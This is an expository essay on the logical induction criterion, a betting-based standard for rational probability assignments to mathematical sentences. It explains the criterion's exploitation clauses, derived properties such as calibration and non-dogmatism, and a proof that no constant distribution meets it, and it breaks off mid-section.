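# Is the logical induction criterion the right standard for rational belief, or only a stronger one?

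## Beliefs as prices: how the criterion works

The logical induction criterion, proposed in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), is a standard for how a reasoner with limited time and computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets. Roughly, the reasoner fails the criterion if some betting strategy that is quick to compute can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

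The criterion concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Garrabrant and colleagues explain it with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, and they can remove that doubt by looking at the coin. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they can settle only by calculating. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this second kind of doubt.

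The criterion fills the gap by relaxing an older betting argument. Its critics accept that some relaxation is necessary, but they object that the new test still rules out beliefs that have nothing wrong with them. Their objection depends on half of one definition, which is easier to follow once the older argument is clear.

### The Dutch book argument

In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, Ramsey measured a person's degrees of belief by the odds at which they would accept a bet. Bruno de Finetti developed the idea further in 1937. Under the usual convention, as Alan Hajek describes it, someone whose degree of belief in heads is one half values a bet that pays one dollar on heads at 50 cents. They are equally ready to buy or sell the bet at that price.

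*Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of a person who believes a sentence S to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells this person a one-dollar bet on S for 51 cents and a one-dollar bet on not-S for another 51 cents. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the person pays $1.02, collects $1, and loses two cents whether or not S is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable at the person's own prices but together guarantee a loss. If the two prices had added up to less than a dollar, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from the person instead of selling them.

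A Dutch book exists against any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability. Those axioms allow no negative probabilities, give every tautology probability 1, and make the probability of "A or B" the sum of the two probabilities when A and B exclude each other. De Finetti called prices that are open to a Dutch book incoherent. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, their proofs allow only a finite number of bets, a restriction that matters later.

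The argument's implications for rationality are less clear than the theorem. Incoherent people may never lose money, because they can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker, and they would be sure to gain if someone offered them the same bets with the sides reversed. The interpretation that best withstands these objections, which is close to Ramsey's own, is that the bets reveal a fault in how the person evaluates options. The person considers each bet fair, but together the bets guarantee a loss. The bookmaker can find the fault by inspecting the person's beliefs, without knowing more about the world than the person does.

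That last condition breaks down for mathematics. Suppose a reasoner prices the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 10 cents without having worked out the digit. A bookmaker who has done the calculation cannot lose. If the digit is a 7, the bookmaker buys the bet for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is not, the bookmaker sells the bet for 10 cents and never has to pay. The axioms also rule out the 10-cent price. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and probability theory does not let a sentence be less probable than something that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

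To be safe from every such bookmaker, a reasoner has to know every theorem, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

The demand also favours blind guesses over prices that reflect a person's evidence. Suppose a person must post a price on a sentence they know to be either a theorem or a contradiction, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 lets the other side guarantee them a loss, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 might turn out to be correct. Weakening the axioms to require certainty only about the tautologies of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", does not help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy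 points out, a person can then satisfy the axioms and still face a sure loss from somebody who knows more logic.

Ian Hacking in 1967 and Eells in 1990 both asked for a weaker betting test that an ordinary, limited reasoner could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues offer one that restricts the bookmaker to strategies a computer can work out in a reasonable time and ignores any winnings that stay below some fixed limit.

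### Worlds, prices and traders

Their definitions describe a reasoner who revises beliefs day by day while proofs slowly arrive.

The proofs come from the *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, each containing the one before. Dₙ holds everything established by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, that have a proof of at most n characters.

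A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence of the language. It is propositionally consistent if the truth values of compound sentences follow from those of their parts, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. A world is *plausible on day n* if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. PC(Dₙ) is the set of all such worlds.

This is a shallow kind of consistency, which Garrabrant and colleagues chose because a limited reasoner cannot spot the deeper contradictions at once. In propositional logic, "the digit is a 3" and "the digit is a 7" are unrelated sentences, so some plausible worlds make both true until the deductive process has established that a digit has only one value. As the process continues, it permanently rules out more worlds. Some sentences stay *undecided*, meaning that the process never proves or refutes them. For each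 of these, worlds in which it is true and worlds in which it is false both remain plausible forever.

A *market* is the reasoner's sequence of belief states P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one per day, which a computer must be able to calculate. Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1, is both the reasoner's probability for the sentence φ on day n and the price of a share that is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with one row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in a new column every day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort. For example, most people already know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum to tell whether it is even.

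A *trader* is a rule that produces an order each day to buy some shares and sell others at that day's prices. It is a formula and not a person, although it is convenient to talk as if it bought and sold. Suppose that on some day φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and the trader buys three shares of φ and sells two shares of ψ. It pays out 1.20 dollars and takes in 60 cents, so the order costs 60 cents on balance. Written as a formula, the order is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Its *net worth in a world* is what the shares pay in that world, less what the trader spent:

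| φ | ψ | Payment from the shares (dollars) | Net worth (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.40 |
| true | false | 3 | 2.40 |
| false | true | −2 | −2.60 |
| false | false | 0 | −0.60 |

The size of a trader's orders can depend on all prices up to and including today's, but only continuously, meaning that a very small change in prices may cause only a very small change in the order. This rule is needed because some sentences refer to their own price, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Without the rule, a trader could buy this sentence whenever it cost less than 50 cents, sell it at any other price, and profit no matter what price the reasoner chose. If the trader's orders are continuous, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

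The other limit is *efficiency*. A program must write out the order rule for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider this particular limit essential. A tighter one would let in fewer traders, which would make the standard easier to meet.

### Exploitation: a risk clause and a gain clause

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be a trader's orders against a given market, with each order's cost included as in the table. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the trader *exploits* the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of values

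{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) | n ∈ ℕ⁺, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

A trader exploits a market if the set of its possible net worths "is bounded below, but not bounded above". This set contains the trader's net worth W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) after n days, for every day n and every world W still plausible on that day. A market is a *logical inductor* if it satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, which requires that no efficient trader exploits it. The definition of exploitation also applies to sequences of beliefs that no computer could calculate, so one can apply the same test to the beliefs that a logical inductor approaches in the limit.

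The definition joins two conditions.

- **The risk clause** (bounded below). There is a fixed sum b such that the trader is never down by more than b, on any day, in any world plausible on that day.
- **The gain clause** (not bounded above). For every sum G, however large, there is some day and some world plausible on that day in which the trader is up by more than G.

A trader can satisfy the gain clause with gains in different worlds, such as a hundred dollars in one and a thousand in another, and need not grow rich in any single world. Neither clause gives the actual world special status. A world counts until the deductive process refutes it, even if that will happen tomorrow, so a world that is never refuted counts forever, even if it is not the actual one.

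These extra worlds protect the reasoner in the risk clause. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys ten shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with a hundred shares, then a thousand. It profits every round, but each time it holds a larger stake that would be worthless in some plausible world. Its possible losses therefore have no limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

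The extra worlds in the gain clause make the reasoner easier to exploit. Suppose that on each day k there is a sentence φₖ that the deductive process has not yet refuted but will refute the next day, and that the reasoner prices it at 1/4ᵏ on day k. A trader that buys 2ᵏ shares of φₖ each day pays 1/2ᵏ dollars for them, and so spends at most one dollar in total. On day k there is still a plausible world in which φₖ is true, and in that world the trader has gained at least 2ᵏ − 1 dollars. A day later that world is ruled out and the shares are worthless. Both clauses hold, so this counts as exploitation, even though the trader loses everything it spent in every world that is never ruled out.

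The definition solves the problem of the bookmaker who knows one more theorem. Suppose a trader buys one share of "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" every day at 10 cents, the sentence is true, and a proof arrives on day t. Until then, the trader is down by at most 10t cents, a finite sum, in the worlds where the sentence is false. The proof rules out those worlds, and every share the trader holds is then worth a dollar. If the reasoner now raises the price to a dollar, the trader can make no further profit. It has won 90 cents on each of t shares, and the reasoner has passed the test. If the price instead stayed at 10 cents forever, the trader's winnings would grow by 90 cents a day without limit, and it would exploit the market. A reasoner can therefore meet the criterion even if it is ignorant of a theorem at first and loses money over it, but not if it keeps ignoring the theorem after the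 proof has arrived.

### Three small cases

If a reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at 45 cents each, every day, a trader can buy one share of each daily for a total of 90 cents. Exactly one of the two is true in any propositionally consistent world, so each pair is worth a dollar. After n days the trader is up 10n cents in every plausible world. It never loses money and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the reasoner. This is the Dutch book of Ramsey and de Finetti, repeated daily.

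This works even if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two unprovable sentences, φ and ψ, for which "φ or ψ" is a theorem. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending five dollars in all. Once the deductive process has produced "φ or ψ", in every remaining world at least one of the two holdings is worth ten dollars. The trader is then at least five dollars ahead, although no proof will ever settle which shares are worth a dollar each. If it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market.

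Suppose a reasoner prices an undecided sentence at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days the trader is up n/2 dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true and down n/2 dollars in the worlds where it is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible, so the gain clause holds but the risk clause fails. The trader therefore does not exploit the market, even if the sentence is true and the trader gets steadily richer in the actual world.

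The trader could limit its risk by buying less, but that would also limit its gains. At a fixed price p, a stake of b dollars buys b/p shares, for a profit of at most b(1 − p)/p dollars. That maximum is b dollars at a price of 50 cents and 99b dollars at one cent, and it grows without bound as p approaches 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues use such falling prices in a proof about a sentence that the deductive process never refutes, but whose price sinks towards zero. A trader buys one share once the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but its number of shares grows without limit. Its gains are therefore unlimited in every world where the sentence is true, which means it exploits the market.

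A variation confines the unlimited gain to one world. Suppose the language contains only the sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with their combinations, and the deductive process never settles any bₖ. The reasoner treats these sentences as independent, each with probability 1/2, like tosses of a fair coin. The price of "b₁ to bₖ are all true" is therefore 1/2ᵏ. On day k, a trader buys one share of that sentence.

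The total cost stays below one dollar, so the risk clause holds. In the world where every bₖ is true, the trader owns n winning shares after n days and is up by more than n − 1 dollars. In any other world, some bₖ is the first to be false, every later purchase is worthless, and the gains stop. The reasoner assigns an even chance to b₁ being false, in which case the trader loses its whole stake. The gain clause still holds because the trader's winnings grow without limit in one world, so the trader exploits the market.

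These prices obey every axiom of probability, so by the theorem of Lehman and Kemeny, no finite set of bets at these prices guarantees the reasoner a loss. The trader here makes infinitely many bets, but even these don't guarantee that the reasoner loses, because the trader's gains grow without limit in only one world. The criterion is stricter than the classical test in this case, though it is much more lenient towards a reasoner who has not yet found a proof.

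### Can any reasoner pass?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion. They list all the efficient traders, put each on a series of budgets, and merge them into one large trader, giving less weight to those later on the list. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader's order could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because orders vary continuously with prices. The merged trader's total gain therefore always stays below a dollar. If any trader on the list exploited the market, the merged trader would too, so none of them can.

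Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. They value it because it shows that the criterion can be met, and because many attractive properties follow from the criterion. They claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of what good reasoning about logical facts involves. The algorithm escapes the coin-toss trader because its prices keep changing from day to day, whereas the reasoner in that example kept to one coherent set of probabilities. Few people would call that reasoner irrational just because one sequence of results, out of infinitely many, would let an opponent gain without limit. This raises the question of whether the gain clause forbids only what is irrational.

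## The case for the criterion: what follows from it

The main defence of the criterion is that many other things people want from a reasoner follow from it. Researchers have never agreed on what would count as a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. They have tended instead to write down properties that a good reasoner ought to have, and then to look for a method that has them. Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 such properties, which they call desiderata. They designed their algorithm to meet only two. A computer must be able to calculate the probabilities, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. The logical induction criterion is their exact version of the second demand, and ten more properties follow:

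| Property | What it asks of the reasoner |
|---|---|
| Coherence in the limit | The beliefs it approaches obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction |
| Approximate coherence | Once it knows that two claims exclude each other, its probabilities for them add up to at most 1, even before it can settle either |
| Learning of statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, it gives a claim the probability with which similar claims are true |
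| Calibration | About 80% of the claims to which it gives probability 80% are true |
| Non-dogmatism | It has no extreme beliefs without a proof |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | It gives some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list |
| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, it predicts sequences as well as an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964 |
| Approximate Bayesianism | It has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem |
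| Introspection | It knows what it believes |
| Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones |

Several of these demands are much older than the criterion, so they were not devised to fit it. I. J. Good proposed a weakened form of coherence in 1950, and Leonard Savage asked for a way to learn statistical patterns in 1967.

The result does not extend to the remaining five properties. The algorithm is not efficient, and it has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well the algorithm handles questions about impossible situations, or old evidence that supports a newly invented theory. The fifth property, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, is that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as it sees more and more instances of it. No computable method can do this and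 also be coherent in the limit.

Gaifman's demand also conflicts with non-dogmatism. Take the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction. If the claim is true, every instance of it is a theorem, because a computer could check all the proofs of a given length. Gaifman's demand would therefore push the claim's probability to 1. But non-dogmatism keeps it below 1, because Gödel's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general claim. No reasoner can have all 17 properties, so we cannot use intuitive appeal alone to decide which ones rationality requires.

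### Where the criterion came from

When the paper that introduces an algorithm also lists its good properties, the list is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the properties could have been selected after the fact. Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* makes this seem less likely for the ten properties.

By his account, he had been pursuing two goals that seemed separate. One was to pass the Benford test, which he proposed in 2014. A reasoner passes if it gives the right probabilities to sentences whose truth values look random to any sufficiently fast program. His example was a sentence saying that a particular value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely quickly, begins with the digit 1. Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many collections of numbers, suggests a probability of about 30%. The other goal was coherence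 in the limit. In 2015 he had an algorithm for each goal but no single algorithm that achieved both.

In February 2016, he noticed that both goals were special cases of a single condition. The condition is that no gambler with limited starting wealth can reach infinite returns by seeing the reasoner's probabilities every day and betting whenever they like. One type of gambler profits from a reasoner that fails the Benford test, and another from a reasoner whose probabilities are incoherent in the limit. On the same day, he and Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the 2016 paper, showed how to construct a market that no gambler with a continuous strategy can exploit. They and their colleagues spent the next six months tidying the theory. As he remembers it, the first algorithm they found already had "basically all the properties" in the final paper, although they had aimed at only two.

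Abram Demski, who worked with Garrabrant on the earlier attempts, argues that the criterion also explains, in terms of Dutch books, why the properties belong together. Without it, one could still prove that the algorithm's prices converge, that they are calibrated and so on, but the results would be a disorganised list, and anyone would be right to ask what lies behind them.

One objection to this is that the betting is unnecessary. Somebody first had to decide that a limited reasoner can realistically come to know whatever a computer can work out in polynomial time, and could then have required that knowledge directly, without mentioning bets. Demski replies that the discovery happened in the opposite order, with the criterion coming first, in the language of Dutch books, and the algorithm soon afterwards.

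His reply fits Garrabrant's account and is a good reason to think that some betting test underlies these properties. It is a weaker reason to accept this particular test, because a more lenient one could be the common source of a shorter list of properties. The critics object to the gain clause because it counts winnings in any plausible world. To find out which properties depend on that clause, one has to look at how the trader in each proof makes its money.

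### Gains in every plausible world

The price of every sentence eventually converges. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by considering a price that doesn't. Suppose the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one share when the price is below 40 cents, sells it when the price is above 60 cents, and repeats. Each round earns at least 20 cents and leaves the trader with no shares, so its profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true. After n rounds it has made at least 20n cents in every plausible world. While it holds a share, it risks at most the 40 cents it paid. Its profit therefore grows without limit while its risk stays bounded, which means it exploits the market.

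As described, this trader breaks the continuity rule, because a tiny change in a price near 40 cents switches its order on or off. The full proof uses a trader that changes its order gradually. For a threshold y and a small width δ, Garrabrant and colleagues define a function of x that is 0 up to y, equals (x − y)/δ between y and y + δ, and is 1 above that. A trader that scales its orders by this function buys a small fraction of a share when x is just past y and a whole share once x reaches y + δ. The other traders in this section need the same change.

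The limit beliefs are also coherent. Gaifman showed that prices form a probability distribution over the consistent worlds if theorems cost a dollar, refuted sentences cost nothing, and, whenever φ and ψ exclude each other, "φ or ψ" costs the sum of their prices.

Suppose the third condition fails, and the prices settle near 30 cents for φ, 30 cents for ψ and 70 cents for "φ or ψ". The trader waits until the deductive process has established that φ and ψ cannot both be true. It then sells a share of "φ or ψ" for 70 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 60 cents. If both sentences are false, no share pays out. If one is true, the trader collects a dollar and owes a dollar. It keeps 10 cents in every plausible world and can repeat the trade the next day.

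Both proofs closely resemble the classical Dutch book argument. The trader's profit does not depend on which plausible world is actual, so even a critic who disregards merely possible gains can accept convergence and coherence in the limit.

### Gains once the deductive process settles the bets

A reasoner can easily get the theorems right in the limit by assigning every sentence probability 0 and changing that to 1 whenever it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues are more interested in what a reasoner believes before it finds the proof.

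Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write down quickly, though their proofs may be very long. A logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction*. They compare the program to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced mathematical facts with little proof, and the logical inductor to his rigorous colleague G. H. Hardy. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy learns to trust the next one long before he can prove it.

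The proof describes a trader that waits for a day n on which φₙ costs less than, say, 90 cents. It buys one share and then waits for the deductive process to prove the sentence. Until then, it can be down by at most the price of one share. Once the sentence is proved, the trader is at least 10 cents ahead in every plausible world, and it looks for another sentence priced below 90 cents. It has to wait for each proof before buying again because, if later proofs take longer and longer, a trader that bought a share every day would hold more and more unproved shares, and its possible losses would have no limit.

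The result extends to relations between sentences. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2. For each input n, the prices of the three possible answers come to total about a dollar by day n, however long the program takes to run.

The criterion also covers some questions about mathematics itself. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, each sentence of the form "no proof with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" is a theorem. A logical inductor therefore learns to believe the nth such sentence by day n, no matter how fast f grows, though it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

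The argument for calibration requires bets that the trader can lose. Suppose 90% of the sentences that a reasoner prices at 80 cents turn out to be true. A simple trader can buy a share in one of these sentences, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then buy the next. I built this trader from the definition of exploitation; it is not the one in the paper's proof. It gains 10 cents a share on average. A bad run may cost it several dollars, but if the frequency of truth settles at 90%, its losses stay within some finite limit while its gains grow without limit. Each settled bet has the same value in every plausible world, so the trader's total can differ between those worlds only because of the one share it still holds.

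In the essay *Radical Probabilism*, Demski points out that this is not a typical Dutch book, because the bookmaker risks money instead of locking in a gain. It still counts as exploitation under the criterion. Anyone who wants to derive calibration from a betting argument has to accept a test that rules out more than guaranteed losses.

The exact theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns the average gap between price and truth,

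Σ wᵢ · (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. Here tᵢ is 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it. The weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1, have an infinite sum, and single out the cases to check. They may depend continuously on the prices, so one can check only the sentences that cost about 80 cents. The average gap tends to 0 if a fast program can find out how the earlier cases ended before the reasoner has to price the next one. Without this feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the gap comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again.

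Feedback matters because even a sensible reasoner can look badly biased without it. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a particular very late digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. But late in a large true block, nearly all the sentences they have judged so far will be true.

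If the reasoner can't quickly compute anything that picks out the true sentences better than chance, the price tends to the fraction of sentences that are true. A logical inductor learns to price "this very late digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents, provided that such digits really are hard to predict. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares at an average profit of 5 cents each. Garrabrant had wanted this kind of result from the Benford test.

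Introspection also concerns claims that the deductive process can settle, here by calculating the reasoner's own prices. The hardest case is a sentence about its own price, the kind that made the continuity rule necessary. For sentences equivalent to "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell in advance whether it will be above or below.

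### Changing one's mind without Bayes' rule

These results also apply to how a reasoner's beliefs may change over time. Under the standard rule, Bayesian updating, a reasoner who learns e replaces the probability of each hypothesis h with the old conditional probability P(h | e), and changes its beliefs in no other way. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this rule and called his alternative radical probabilism. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* presents logical induction as one detailed version of that alternative.

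The Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating assumes that the bookmaker knows how the reasoner will update. A mathematician in the middle of a long calculation does not know where it will lead, and the bookmaker should not know either. On Jeffrey's view, almost any single change of mind is therefore permissible.

A long series of changes is more constrained, because prices must still converge and be calibrated. Today's price must also equal the price the reasoner expects to set later. Suppose φ costs 60 cents today, and the reasoner charges 50 cents for a certificate that pays whatever φ costs next week. A bookmaker buys the certificate from the reasoner and sells the reasoner a share of φ. Next week the certificate pays exactly enough to buy the share back, and the bookmaker keeps the 10-cent difference. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to satisfy an approximate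 version of this condition.

Bayesian updating does not guarantee convergence. Demski describes a reasoner who considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same margin. The coin is actually fair, so the balance of evidence wanders at random and returns to even infinitely often, and the reasoner keeps switching between the two hypotheses forever.

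A Bayesian might answer that this reasoner assigned zero probability to the coin being fair, and so has no reason to care how its method performs if the coin is fair. Demski responds that the real world is too complicated for any reasoner to write down as a hypothesis, so a method has to work acceptably even when all of the reasoner's hypotheses are false.

### Gains in some plausible worlds only

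Non-dogmatism relies on the disputed part of the gain clause. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit price of a sentence φ is above 0 unless the theory refutes φ, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. The proof of the first half uses the trader from the earlier example of a sinking price. This trader buys another share of φ each time the price halves and never spends more than a dollar in total. If the price sank to 0, the trader's gains would have no limit in the worlds where φ is true. The proof of the second half uses a trader that buys the negation of φ in the same way.

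In worlds where φ is false, the trader loses everything it has spent. If φ is undecided, no later proof will remove those worlds. The theorem itself depends on gains made in only some plausible worlds, as a simple example shows. If a reasoner prices an undecided sentence at 0 from the first day, a trader can take a million free shares without risk, but they are worth nothing in worlds where the sentence is false. A weaker criterion that counted only gains made in every plausible world would allow that price.

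Non-dogmatism also lets one add a new axiom ψ by conditioning on it. The conditional probability P(φ | ψ) is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ), so P(ψ) must be above 0. Non-dogmatism ensures this because the probability of an unrefuted sentence never falls to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs meet the criterion for the enlarged theory.

*Uniform non-dogmatism* extends the guarantee from single sentences to whole theories. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner that priced each axiom at 50 cents and treated them as independent would price the first n together at 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0. It would rule out the theory as a whole while leaving each axiom open. A logical inductor cannot do this, because for any list of sentences that a computer can produce and that is consistent with what the reasoner starts from, there is some ε > 0 such that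 every sentence on the list has a limit price of at least ε. If ZFC is consistent, applying the theorem to the conjunctions of its first n axioms, for every n, gives the whole theory a positive probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in an appendix. A simpler trader, derived here from the definitions, illustrates the kind of gain involved. If the limit prices of the conjunctions tended to 0, then for every k the trader could spend 2⁻ᵏ dollars on the first conjunction it found priced below 2⁻ᵏ. It would risk one dollar in total, and its gains would grow without bound in a world where all the axioms are true. If even one axiom is false, only finitely many of the conjunctions can be true.

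The *Occam bounds* say how far from 0 and 1 the limit price must stay. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. There is a constant C > 0, the same for all sentences, such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ))

for every φ that the theory does not refute, where P∞ is the limit price. If the theory does not prove φ, the price is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)). Simple claims thus get more protection than complicated ones. Each additional 20 bits of description lower the guaranteed minimum by a factor of about a million.

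Suppose no constant C works. Then for every j, some unrefuted sentence φ has a limit price below 2^(−2j) · 2^(−κ(φ)), and a trader can again exploit this. For each sentence φ and each j, it reserves 2^(−j) · 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars and spends them if the price falls that low, which buys at least 2ʲ shares. No computer can calculate κ(φ) exactly, but the trader can use the shortest description it has found so far. The numbers 2^(−κ(φ)) add up to at most 1 over all sentences, so the trader never spends more than a dollar. For every j, there is a day and a plausible world in which it is up by at least 2ʲ − 1 dollars. These worlds may differ for different j, so the trader's gains may be bounded in each one, but it still succeeds because the gain clause lets it combine gains from many worlds.

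The last theorem concerns learning from experience. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which mathematicians call a *universal semimeasure*, gives some probability to every sequence of observations that a computer program could generate, and more to sequences with short programs. No computer can calculate it exactly. Now add new sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, about which the theory has no information, and let them stand for observations. If M is the universal semimeasure, there is a constant C > 0 such that

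P∞(σ) > C · M(σ)

for every finite string σ of outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the reverse fails, so the limit beliefs are strictly better in this sense. They give positive probability, for example, to the set of all ways of completing Peano arithmetic, which no universal semimeasure does. Since the deductive process never settles the new sentences, a trader who bets on one string of outcomes can win only in worlds where that string occurs.

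The coin-toss reasoner from the previous section, who treats each bₖ as an independent toss of a fair coin, violates this theorem. A short program prints an endless run of heads, so M gives a run of heads a probability that stays above some fixed positive number, however long the run. The reasoner gives k heads in a row a probability of 1/2ᵏ, which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of M's probability.

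Suppose the coin then comes up heads a million times in a row. The coin-toss reasoner still assigns a probability of one half to heads on the next toss. A logical inductor's limit price for k heads in a row stays above some fixed positive number however large k is, so its conditional probability of another head approaches 1 as the run continues. The same is true of every other pattern a computer could generate. As a result, its limit prices can never be exactly those for fair, independent tosses, even if the tosses are fair and independent.

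## The case that it is too strong: no fixed beliefs can satisfy it

The coin-toss reasoner is one case of a general result. If infinitely many questions stay open, no reasoner whose prices never change can meet the criterion. Even the beliefs that a logical inductor approaches in the limit fail it if they are held fixed from the first day. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), a short forum post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, proves this using little more than the definition of exploitation and some arithmetic.

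### A trader that exploits any constant market

A *constant market* has the same prices every day. Suppose such a market prices sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the deductive process never settles. Their combinations form a tree that splits in two at every step. Level 1 holds "b₁" and "not b₁", level 2 holds the four combinations of b₁ and b₂, and level m holds 2ᵐ sentences, one for each way of assigning true or false to b₁ through bₘ. In every plausible world, exactly one sentence on each level is true.

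The prices on a level must therefore add up to one dollar. Otherwise a trader could run a Dutch book every day, as in the earlier case of a sentence and its negation at 45 cents each. For the same reason, each sentence must cost as much as its two continuations together.

Diffractor's trader works through the tree from the top, one sentence a day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it gets back exactly what it paid. It can trade forever without being down more than one dollar, so the risk clause holds.

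Level 10 has 1,024 sentences, and their prices add up to a dollar, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. In a world where the sentence is true, the trader is then up by at least $1,023. The figures keep growing further down the tree:

| Level | Sentences on the level | Shares of the cheapest that $1 buys, at least | Net worth if that sentence is true, at least | Day on which the trader finishes the level |
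|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | $1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | $1,023 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | $1,048,575 | 2,097,150 |

The gain clause also holds, so the trader exploits the market. If a sentence's price is zero, "a dollar's worth" of it is not a definite number of shares, but the trader can avoid this problem by never buying more than n + 1 shares on day n. That cap is high enough for every figure in the table, and it keeps the trader's orders continuous.

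So far, the gains on different levels could come from different worlds, which the gain clause allows, but Diffractor shows that a single world is enough. One path starts at the top of the tree and always follows the cheaper of the two continuations. The price at least halves at each step, so the path's sentence on level m costs at most 1/2ᵐ dollars. In the world where every sentence on the path is true, the trader's net worth has no upper limit.

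The trader's gains are this large only on rare days. In that world, it holds shares in the true sentence of level 10 on one day out of 1,024, and on the other 1,023 days it is down a full dollar. It never collects the gain, because the next day it sells the shares for the same dollar it paid.

If the constant prices are those of fair coin tosses, this happens in every world, because all the sentences on a level cost the same and one of them is always true. The coin-toss trader described earlier bought shares and kept them, and its gains grew steadily in the one world where every toss came up heads. The gains of Diffractor's trader reach higher and higher peaks in every world, but it keeps none of them.

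### A gap in the proof, and its repair

The tree is easy to build when the sentences stand for coin tosses that no proof can settle. Diffractor claims that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every deductive process for the theorems of a consistent theory has a similar tree. For Peano arithmetic, Diffractor builds the tree from consistency statements. The first is that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the second is that it remains consistent with the first added as an axiom, and so on.

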